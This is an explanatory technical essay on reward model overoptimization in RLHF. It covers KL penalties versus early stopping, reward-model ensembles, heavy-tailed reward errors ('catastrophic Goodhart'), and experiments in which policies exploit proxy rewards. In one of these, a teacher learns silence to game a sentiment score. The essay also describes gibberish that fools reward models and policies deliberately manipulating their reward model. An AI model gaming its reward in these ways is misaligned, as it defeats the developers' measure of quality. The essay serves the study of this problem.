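Stopping a run early and adding a KL penalty both limit how far a policy moves from its reference model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI compared the two in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. At a given KL divergence, their penalized policies earned no more true reward than policies trained without a penalty, which suggests that the penalty mainly affects where a run ends. They also fitted curves to the rise and fall of the true reward, a pattern that had appeared in human judgments in OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment.

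### A reward model in place of human judges

To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10 percent of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

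They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO in some experiments and best-of-n sampling in others, and scored the results with the gold model. They set β to 0 in every PPO run except those that tested the penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which response a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of samples grew.

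| Samples | Chosen response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A claim about potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score is noisy on a single question, and clear trends appear only in averages over many. The gold model is also an imperfect measure of answer quality, since it scores the pothole answer above the correct one, the sponge.

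In this set-up, overoptimization can come only from differences between the proxy and the gold model. The experiment can't detect cases where the labels differ from what the researchers want, as happened in 2019 when labelers preferred copied summaries. In a forum post about *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the team wrote that the mismatch between labels and what researchers want may well be the larger part of the problem.

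### The fitted curves

Anthropic's team had found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of d = √KL. The average gold reward R followed

R(d) = d (a − b·d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (a − b·log d) for PPO

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each set of runs. In both formulas, a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first and b sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down.

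To find the peak for PPO, set the derivative of R to zero. The derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the reward there is b·d. The true reward falls back to its starting level when log d = a/b, which means d = exp(a/b). This is e times the distance of the peak, so the KL divergence at that point is e², or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20 nats. It falls to zero at d = exp(2.5), or about 12.2, which is a KL divergence of 148 nats.

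| KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 0.00 |
| 200 | −0.84 |

The curve is flat near its peak. For any a and b, a policy with half the peak's KL divergence gets 95 percent of the best reward, and a policy with twice the divergence gets 92 percent. Larger errors lose more reward, especially past the peak. A policy gets 85 percent at a quarter of the peak's divergence, but 61 percent at four times the divergence. A developer who isn't sure where the peak is should therefore stop a little early.

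The best-of-n formula is better supported than the PPO formula. The team chose it using data for up to 1,000 samples, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. They also fitted the PPO formula to low divergences and checked it against higher ones, but they had already seen those data when they chose its form.

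The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made predictions at large divergences substantially worse. The team also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d. The best fits used a very small power, which behaves almost like a logarithm, so the extra parameter helped little.

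### How reward model size, data and policy size move the peak

With PPO, the same value of *a* fit proxies of all sizes, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because *b* appears in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects. In the invented example, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the best reward from 1.79 to 3.09. This fits the later finding in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that a larger reward model works well with a weaker penalty.

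Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly helped, but training on 8,000 different ones clearly did.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of how they reached that error, and they found weak evidence for this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a later replication, gives reason for caution. Among five proxies that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest held-out error did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower errors did.

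The OpenAI team could not find a simple rule for how a and b change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL budget of K nats, can then gain at most

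σ √( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data set a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The policy knows nothing about the rest, and the best of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2·log N) above the average.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, it should rise by only about 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in reward. They used best-of-n and a method that tilts the reference model toward high-scoring responses. The 2.3-nat figure shouldn't carry over to PPO, which uses much more KL divergence for the same gain.

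A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. They tested only these two sizes, so a trend could still exist over a wider range.

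### Why PPO uses more KL than best-of-n

When best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest proxy score, its KL divergence from the reference model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all responses by proxy score. If u is the fraction of the reference model's output that ranks below a given response, the best of n samples is n·u^(n−1) times as likely to land at u as a single sample is. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over winning responses, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

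*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. The derivation assumes that the same response almost never appears twice. If a model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 60,000 samples, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if every response is rarer than about 1 in 70 billion. Long responses usually are that rare, but short answers such as "A sponge" may not be. The divergences OpenAI's team reported for the largest values of n are therefore best read as upper limits.

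Best-of-n stays close to the reference model because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt. PPO changes the policy in small successive steps, and without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the experiment, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimize against the reward model.

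KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare methods, as results from OpenAI's 2020 summaries had already suggested. Some changes to the policy add to the divergence without affecting either reward. For example, the policy may come to prefer one of two equally good phrasings. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n, unlike PPO, comes close to the highest reward possible at a given divergence.

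The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. PPO's true reward was lower at first but peaked higher than best-of-n's. KL divergence is still useful for a single method, and each curve in the experiment is smooth.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of these failures as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

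The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a proxy score x above the average, the true reward is on average above its own mean by

x · Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(error) )

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain why the true reward eventually fell. Errors that are extreme more often might explain it, and a later theorem covers that case.

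The researchers mainly blame the extremal effect, in which the policy reaches text unlike anything in the proxy's training data and the proxy's rules stop working. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They link this effect to b, which would explain why b falls as proxies become larger and more robust. They link the regressional effect to the difference between how fast the proxy score rises and a.

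In the causal effect, the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, this would look much like the regressional effect. The adversarial effect requires a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. The team thought its models were too weak to do that and warned that the fitted laws might not hold for more capable ones.

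A reader of the forum post doubted that these effects separate as neatly as the formula's two terms. The team defended the separation only for some kinds of random noise and agreed that the other boundaries were blurry. The curves fit well with or without this interpretation, so the classification is a plausible explanation of a and b, but the experiment didn't measure it.

### The predicted gain from repeated retraining

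The PPO formula also predicts the gain from retraining the reward model in rounds, as Anthropic did. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)), so all k rounds together gain

R = d ( a − b·log d + b·log k )

This is b·d·log k more than a single round would give. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a policy that reaches 20 nats in one round gains 1.79. If it covers the same distance in four rounds, the predicted gain is 4.28. Retraining reduces the loss from b but does not reduce the regressional effect.

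The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as good for the current policy as the first was for the original one. It also assumes that distances in d add up. Two rounds of 4 nats each cover a distance of 2 + 2 = 4, which corresponds to 16 nats from the original policy, not 8. The formula must fail when k is very large, because it gives higher values for ever shorter rounds and the PPO law doesn't hold at short distances.

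The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues partly tests the formula. Their gains shrank with each round, which is compatible with log k. But their best results came from restarting the policy every round, while the formula describes a policy that continues training from one round to the next. When they continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Those policies had already overoptimized and lost much of their variety, so a and b are unlikely to have stayed constant. Shorter rounds that ended before the peak would be a fairer test.

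### The penalty test

To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy at several values of β. They plotted each run's proxy and gold rewards against its KL divergence.

Runs with a larger penalty coefficient β leveled off at a smaller KL divergence, but runs that reached the same divergence had about the same gold reward. A developer could therefore have obtained the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence, which is why the paper compares the penalty to early stopping.

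At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than policies trained without one. This makes sense, because the penalty discourages drift that doesn't raise the proxy reward. But the gold reward didn't rise, so the extra proxy reward was all error, and the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The team turned the penalty off for its other experiments.

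Suppose the true reward follows the invented curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4, and the proxy reward rises by 1 for each unit of d. The penalized reward d − β·d² is then highest at d = 1/(2β). A β of about 0.11 would end the run near the true reward's peak of 1.79, at 20 nats. With β = 0.05, the run would continue to 100 nats and the true reward would drop to 0.79, while with β = 0.2 it would end at about 6 nats with a true reward of 1.58. The penalty is useful because a run that levels off doesn't have to be stopped at an exact time. But it doesn't locate the peak, so a developer needs some measure of true reward to choose either β or the stopping point.

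The result also changes how to read the earlier experiments. The policies trained without a penalty in 2019 wrote gibberish, and InstructGPT's labelers gave low ratings at β = 0, but neither experiment compared penalized and unpenalized policies at the same divergence. Both are good evidence that too much drift is harmful, but they do not show whether the penalty does anything that stopping training at the right time would not.

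### Doubts about the result

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the penalty result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings of the training algorithm. The team mostly used default PPO settings. When a reader of the forum post about the paper asked for details, the reply was that the team had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but not with some other settings. The team was less confident in this result than in the others.

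Another reader asked whether the team had measured the equivalence. It had only seen that the gold curves overlapped, and had not measured the KL divergence between a penalized policy and an early-stopped one. The two policies can't be identical, because their proxy scores differ, and they could be quite different despite earning the same gold reward.

The unequal proxy scores also surprised one reader because a large enough proxy with enough data would agree with the gold model almost perfectly. A penalty that raised the proxy reward at a given divergence would then have to raise the gold reward too, so the equivalence with early stopping should fail for very good reward models. The team had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence and that these extra steps lead to more exploitation of the proxy. It guessed that this effect might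 disappear once reward models are good enough. The team did not test these guesses in the paper.

PPO limits each update, which also slows drift from the starting model, so even the runs with β = 0 had some restraint. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and wrote that they did not know why. The experiment shows that the penalty did not increase the true reward in PPO runs that already had a working step limit, but the result may not hold for algorithms without one.

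### Ensembles with a small KL penalty

Coste and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the penalty when they combined it with several reward models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. They trained most of their proxies, which had 44 million parameters, on comparisons for 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they mislabeled 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

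They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the five scores in three ways. The mean rule averages them. The worst-case rule takes the lowest. The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance, so disagreement among the proxies lowers the reward.

For example, suppose four proxies give a bad response a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give a good response 1.5. The bad response has a mean of 2 and wins under the mean rule. Its worst-case score is 1, and its uncertainty-weighted score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, with λ = 0.5 and a variance of 4, so the good response wins under both cautious rules.

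With best-of-n, neither cautious rule led to any overoptimization, even at 12,500 samples. With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. In runs extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the true reward stayed close to its best level.

With a single proxy and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong (β = 0.2) to prevent overoptimization, and the true reward was significantly lower. If the penalty acts like early stopping, this is probably because it stopped these runs before the true reward peaked.

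The ensemble result is compatible with the OpenAI team's conclusion. A better reward signal changes the curve of true reward against KL divergence, as a larger proxy does, and the small penalty then keeps the policy from reaching the point where true reward starts to fall. Coste and colleagues showed that a weak penalty can be enough when the reward is harder to exploit, but they did not test whether stopping the ensemble runs early would have worked just as well, so the penalty may have no benefit of its own.

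The KL figures in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of the log-ratio rather than the log-ratio itself. Their estimate is close to the true divergence only when the policy has barely changed. For a log-ratio of 20, the usual estimate is 20 and theirs is 200. The difference affects where a curve's peak appears on the KL axis, but not whether the true reward falls during training.

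Before this study, a reader had asked OpenAI's team whether ten reward models of 10 million parameters would beat one of 100 million. The team guessed that a simple ensemble would do a lot worse. The later results compare an ensemble with one of its own members rather than with a single model of the same total size, so they don't settle the question. They do show that the gains from an ensemble add to those from larger reward models.

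### How much caution the penalty calls for

The three ensemble rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive them from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper from June 2026. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p that the ensemble's scores approximate. They then imagine an adversary who shifts this distribution to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β for each nat by which the new distribution diverges from p. The reward that results is

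r̃ = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where the average is over p. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and r̃ is the mean. When β is close to 0, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score and r̃ is the worst case. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

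In the example with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the formula gives 1.82 at β = 10, close to the mean of 2. At β = 0.01 it gives 1.00, the lowest score. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters under a strong penalty, but a weak penalty requires much more caution about the reward. Coste and colleagues likewise found that the cautious rules had their clearest advantage over a single reward model when the penalty was small.

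The numbers agree less well. At β = 0.01, the formula gives λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 in Coste and colleagues' main results. In the example, λ = 50 would give the bad response a score of −198, far below what any of the five models gave it. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation becomes too pessimistic when β is small. They add that the β for drift and the β for caution need not be equal, and that a freely chosen λ may be correcting for variances that don't reflect the real uncertainty. With only five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent of its value.

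All of these rules depend on disagreement between the reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, averaging its scores leads to the same policy as the true reward if the errors are unbiased. If every member makes the same error, averaging doesn't remove it, and neither the lowest score nor the variance reveals it. Coste and colleagues mislabeled some comparisons at random, so their five models had no consistent bias to learn. The exploits that survived ensembling in *Helping or Herding?* arose with human-labeled comparisons.

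## The heavy-tailed error theorem: failure at a small KL divergence

Keeping the KL divergence from the reference model small can fail as a safeguard if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true reward. In OpenAI's 2020 and 2022 experiments, by contrast, true reward fell only at a large KL divergence.

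### Light and heavy tails

The proxy reward is r = r\* + X, where r\* is the true reward and X is the reward model's error. Both vary across responses sampled from the reference model, and the theorem depends on how quickly their extreme values become rare. Let p(t) be the probability that a quantity exceeds t. The quantity's distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, e^(at)·p(t) grows without limit as t increases, so p(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed.

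A bell curve is light-tailed, so a value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 1 in 10^23. A distribution where the probability of a value above t is p(t) = t^−3 is heavy-tailed, and a value above 10 has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues call a reward heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well and its largest values are big enough.

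### Light-tailed, independent error

The favourable result is that the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. It assumes that the true reward r\* and the error X are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and that r\* has no upper limit. Independence means that the reward model overrates good and bad responses equally often and by equal amounts.

The factor exp(r/β) in the optimal policy π\* splits into exp(r\*/β) · exp(X/β). Because the error X is independent of the true reward r\*, the second factor has the same average for good and bad responses. The distribution of true reward therefore shifts exactly as it would with a perfect reward model, and the error only adds KL divergence. Suppose r\* and X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy has an average true reward of 2 and a KL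 divergence of 4 nats. A perfect reward model would give the same true reward at 2 nats.

Strictly, the result requires tails that fall faster than an exponential, like those of a bell curve. With exponential tails, the rescaling factor Z(x) becomes infinite once β is small enough, so no optimal policy exists.

### Heavy-tailed error

Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not. The proxy reward is then heavy-tailed too. To build a policy that exploits this, choose a gain c and a high threshold t, and let p(t) be the reference model's probability of a response with a proxy reward above t. Scale up the probabilities of those responses by a single factor so that they sum to c/t, and scale down the rest by another so that the total is still 1.

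The boosted responses each earn more than t, so together they add at least (c/t) · t = c to the average proxy reward. The other responses contribute almost as much as before. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log( 1/p(t) )

Because the tail is heavy, for any positive a, p(t) is larger than e^(−at) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than at, and the KL divergence is less than ca. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or more. The proof works for every c, so the proxy reward has no upper limit.

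The table shows the KL divergence needed to gain about 10 points with three different tails. The last tail is close to that of a bell curve.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | p(t) = t^−3 | p(t) = e^−t | p(t) = e^(−t²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats | 5 million nats |

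When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by a given amount with less KL divergence if it favors rarer, more extreme responses. With an exponential tail, how extreme the responses are makes little difference, and with a normal distribution, favoring more extreme ones takes far more KL divergence.

True reward can't rise in the same way if it is light-tailed. The formula for the penalized reward implies that any policy's average reward is at most β log Z + β · KL. Applied to r\* instead of r, this bound is finite and approaches the reference model's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. If r\* is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at 0.0003 nats can gain at most about 0.024σ. For the heavy-tailed proxy reward, Z is infinite at every β, so the penalized reward has no maximum and the formula for π\* doesn't define a policy.

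This result does not assume independence. It also applies to a policy that generates one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text and any reweighting of whole responses corresponds to some set of token probabilities.

Kwa and colleagues named the failure "catastrophic Goodhart" by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill completely. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that began the work, objected that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe. The team replied that a model no better aligned than before training is a bad outcome for a developer.

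### A response with probability e^−100

An invented example shows the same effect with a single response. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response with probability e^−100, about 4 × 10^−44. Such a number isn't unusual. An ordinary 50-token response has this probability if its tokens have an average log probability of −2. Moving 1 percent of the policy's probability onto this response, and shrinking everything else in proportion, gives a KL divergence of

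0.01 · log( 0.01/e^−100 ) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.94 nats

If the reward model wrongly scores the response at a million, the average proxy reward rises by 10,000. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the KL penalty subtracts less than 0.02 points. For the penalty to outweigh the gain, β would have to be above 10,000.

The policy makes this response e^95 times as likely but gives it only 1 percent of the time, so its log-ratio has little weight in the KL divergence. A small KL budget limits how often a policy can give a very unlikely response, but not how bad the response is or how highly the reward model scores it. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the policy could still give this response about once in a thousand times. If the response did serious harm, that could be too often, even though the average true reward would barely change.

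A penalty without a cap on KL divergence would restrain the policy even less. Giving the response every time produces a KL divergence of 100 nats, which is a penalty of 2 points at β = 0.02, and earns a reward of a million points. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the low-KL policies as one family of high scorers, and think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence. They expect rare, extreme exploits when a developer caps the KL divergence. The policy can then raise its proxy reward by making these exploits more extreme without making them more frequent.

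### Whether training would find such responses

The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that PPO reaches them. Sampling the response in the example from a policy near the reference model would take around 10^43 attempts, so training would have to approach it through a series of more likely responses.

The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* originally said that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by watching its behaviour. A reader pointed out that training would have to sample some of the extreme responses, whose rewards would stand out as outliers. The team agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but remained concerned about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect.

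To see the failure in training, Kwa and colleagues ran PPO on Pythia 1B, a small open model. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the response used the word "the". A controller adjusted β to move the KL divergence toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later, "the" filled much of its output and the proxy reward passed a billion. This run shows that a heavy-tailed error can overwhelm a KL controller, but it is weaker evidence of failure at a small KL divergence, because text like this is probably far from the reference model. The team notes that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

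In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a reward heavy-tailed without changing how it ranked responses. They raised the absolute value of each score to a power and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With the stretched scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. A different divergence, which penalizes very large probability ratios more heavily, prevented the collapse.

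The original and stretched scores rank every pair of responses the same way, so they have the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, and measuring that accuracy can't reveal whether a reward has dangerous tails.

### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Nobody can observe a reward model's error directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the model's scores instead. If the scores are light-tailed, the error probably is too, unless a heavy-tailed true reward happens to cancel a heavy-tailed error, which they consider unlikely.

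They tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a tail declines.

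The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were both close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The result for Llama's text matters more because a chat model is a much more realistic reference model than a random string generator.

Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the team also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. In the e^−100 example, the policy gained 10,000 points with less than a tenth of that divergence.

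Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that scores of model-written responses are often skewed overall, but that their upper tail closely follows a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts were not normally distributed. However, all four sets were skewed toward low values, and the theorem concerns extremely high ones.

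Such samples can still miss large errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave optimized gibberish an average score of 43.78, versus 17.48 for GPT-5's answers. An error this large is serious if a policy often produces gibberish. But producing it 1 percent of the time would add only about a quarter of a point to the average reward, so this isn't the failure the theorem describes.

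Current reward models therefore seem unlikely to cause catastrophic Goodhart at a very small KL divergence, but other sources of reward might. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would remove the tail, but the agent would then be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Clipping is less of a problem for a reward model whose scores have no natural scale.

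### When the error depends on quality

The favourable theorem requires independence, which critics of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found implausible. One gave the example of smiling faces as a measure of happiness. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. The team agreed that independence is a strong assumption, but they had wanted to show that optimization can fail even under it.

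Kwa and colleagues also show that a seemingly harmless change breaks the favourable result. Suppose r\* follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when r\* is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The reward model is then perfectly accurate about the best responses, yet true reward no longer grows without limit, because a very high score is much more likely to come from an overrated ordinary response than from an outstanding one. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the true reward at 0. It should be 1, because ordinary responses with r\* near 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score, but true reward stops growing in either case.

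The outcome is worse if the error varies most among bad responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that stronger selection then drives true reward toward the level where the error varies most. If that level is below average, best-of-n sampling eventually does worse than picking a response at random, even though each response's error is normally distributed. In one of their simulations, this decline occurred even though the proxy ranked responses correctly 83 percent of the time.

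Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If μ₁ is higher but σ₂ is larger, right answers win at first and wrong ones eventually take over. The turning point is at roughly

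n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) )

With means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this is about 3,000 samples, or a KL divergence of 7 nats.

The formula for π\* multiplies each group's total probability by exp( μ/β + σ²/(2β²) ). With the same numbers and a reference model that is right half the time, the optimal policy is right 82 percent of the time at β = 0.5, where the KL divergence is 2.7 nats. At β = 0.2, where the divergence is 29 nats, it is right less than 1 percent of the time. Light tails alone are therefore compatible with the rise and fall that OpenAI observed.

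Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependence between error and quality explains OpenAI's 2022 result, but they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of RLHF so far.

It is unclear how common the problem is. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, and found few declines, all in coding. But they had only 32 responses per prompt, so selecting among them could produce a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 nats.

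### Staying close to an imitation of people

The heavy-tail theorem requires enormous rewards, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a small KL divergence can be unsafe even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The paper's concern is the reference model, which only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust.

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence can be small in one direction and infinite in the other. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and an imitator takes it with probability 1 in 200 but otherwise matches the person. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes that action.

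Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. One such explanation is that people behave as usual until some event happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. Before the event, it makes the same predictions as the ordinary explanation, so no amount of past data counts against it. If the extra clause takes Δ bits to write down, the explanation keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the ordinary one.

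After the event, a policy can therefore switch to maximizing the reward while adding at most about Δ log 2 nats of KL divergence. If Δ is 20 bits, the total is about 14 nats, no matter how long the policy continues. More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly.

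They tested the idea by using PPO to train a teacher in a simulated conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the teacher's reference model. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. With a fixed β, either the reward overwhelmed the penalty or the penalty stopped the teacher from learning, so the team built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget. They used budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. The larger budget is only 0.08 nats per token, compared with about 0.42 in OpenAI's 2019 sentiment task.

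The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the student was more likely to stay silent if the teacher did. The teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue, so further silence added little KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewarded turns into the conversation. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time.

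If Mixtral produces a pattern once in 22,000 conversations, a policy can produce it every time at a KL divergence of about 10 nats from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they think the policy was further from human behaviour than from the model. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The experiment also doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes the reward, and the team acknowledges that its models were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The experiment does show that a total KL budget that is small per token can still allow a lasting change in behaviour.

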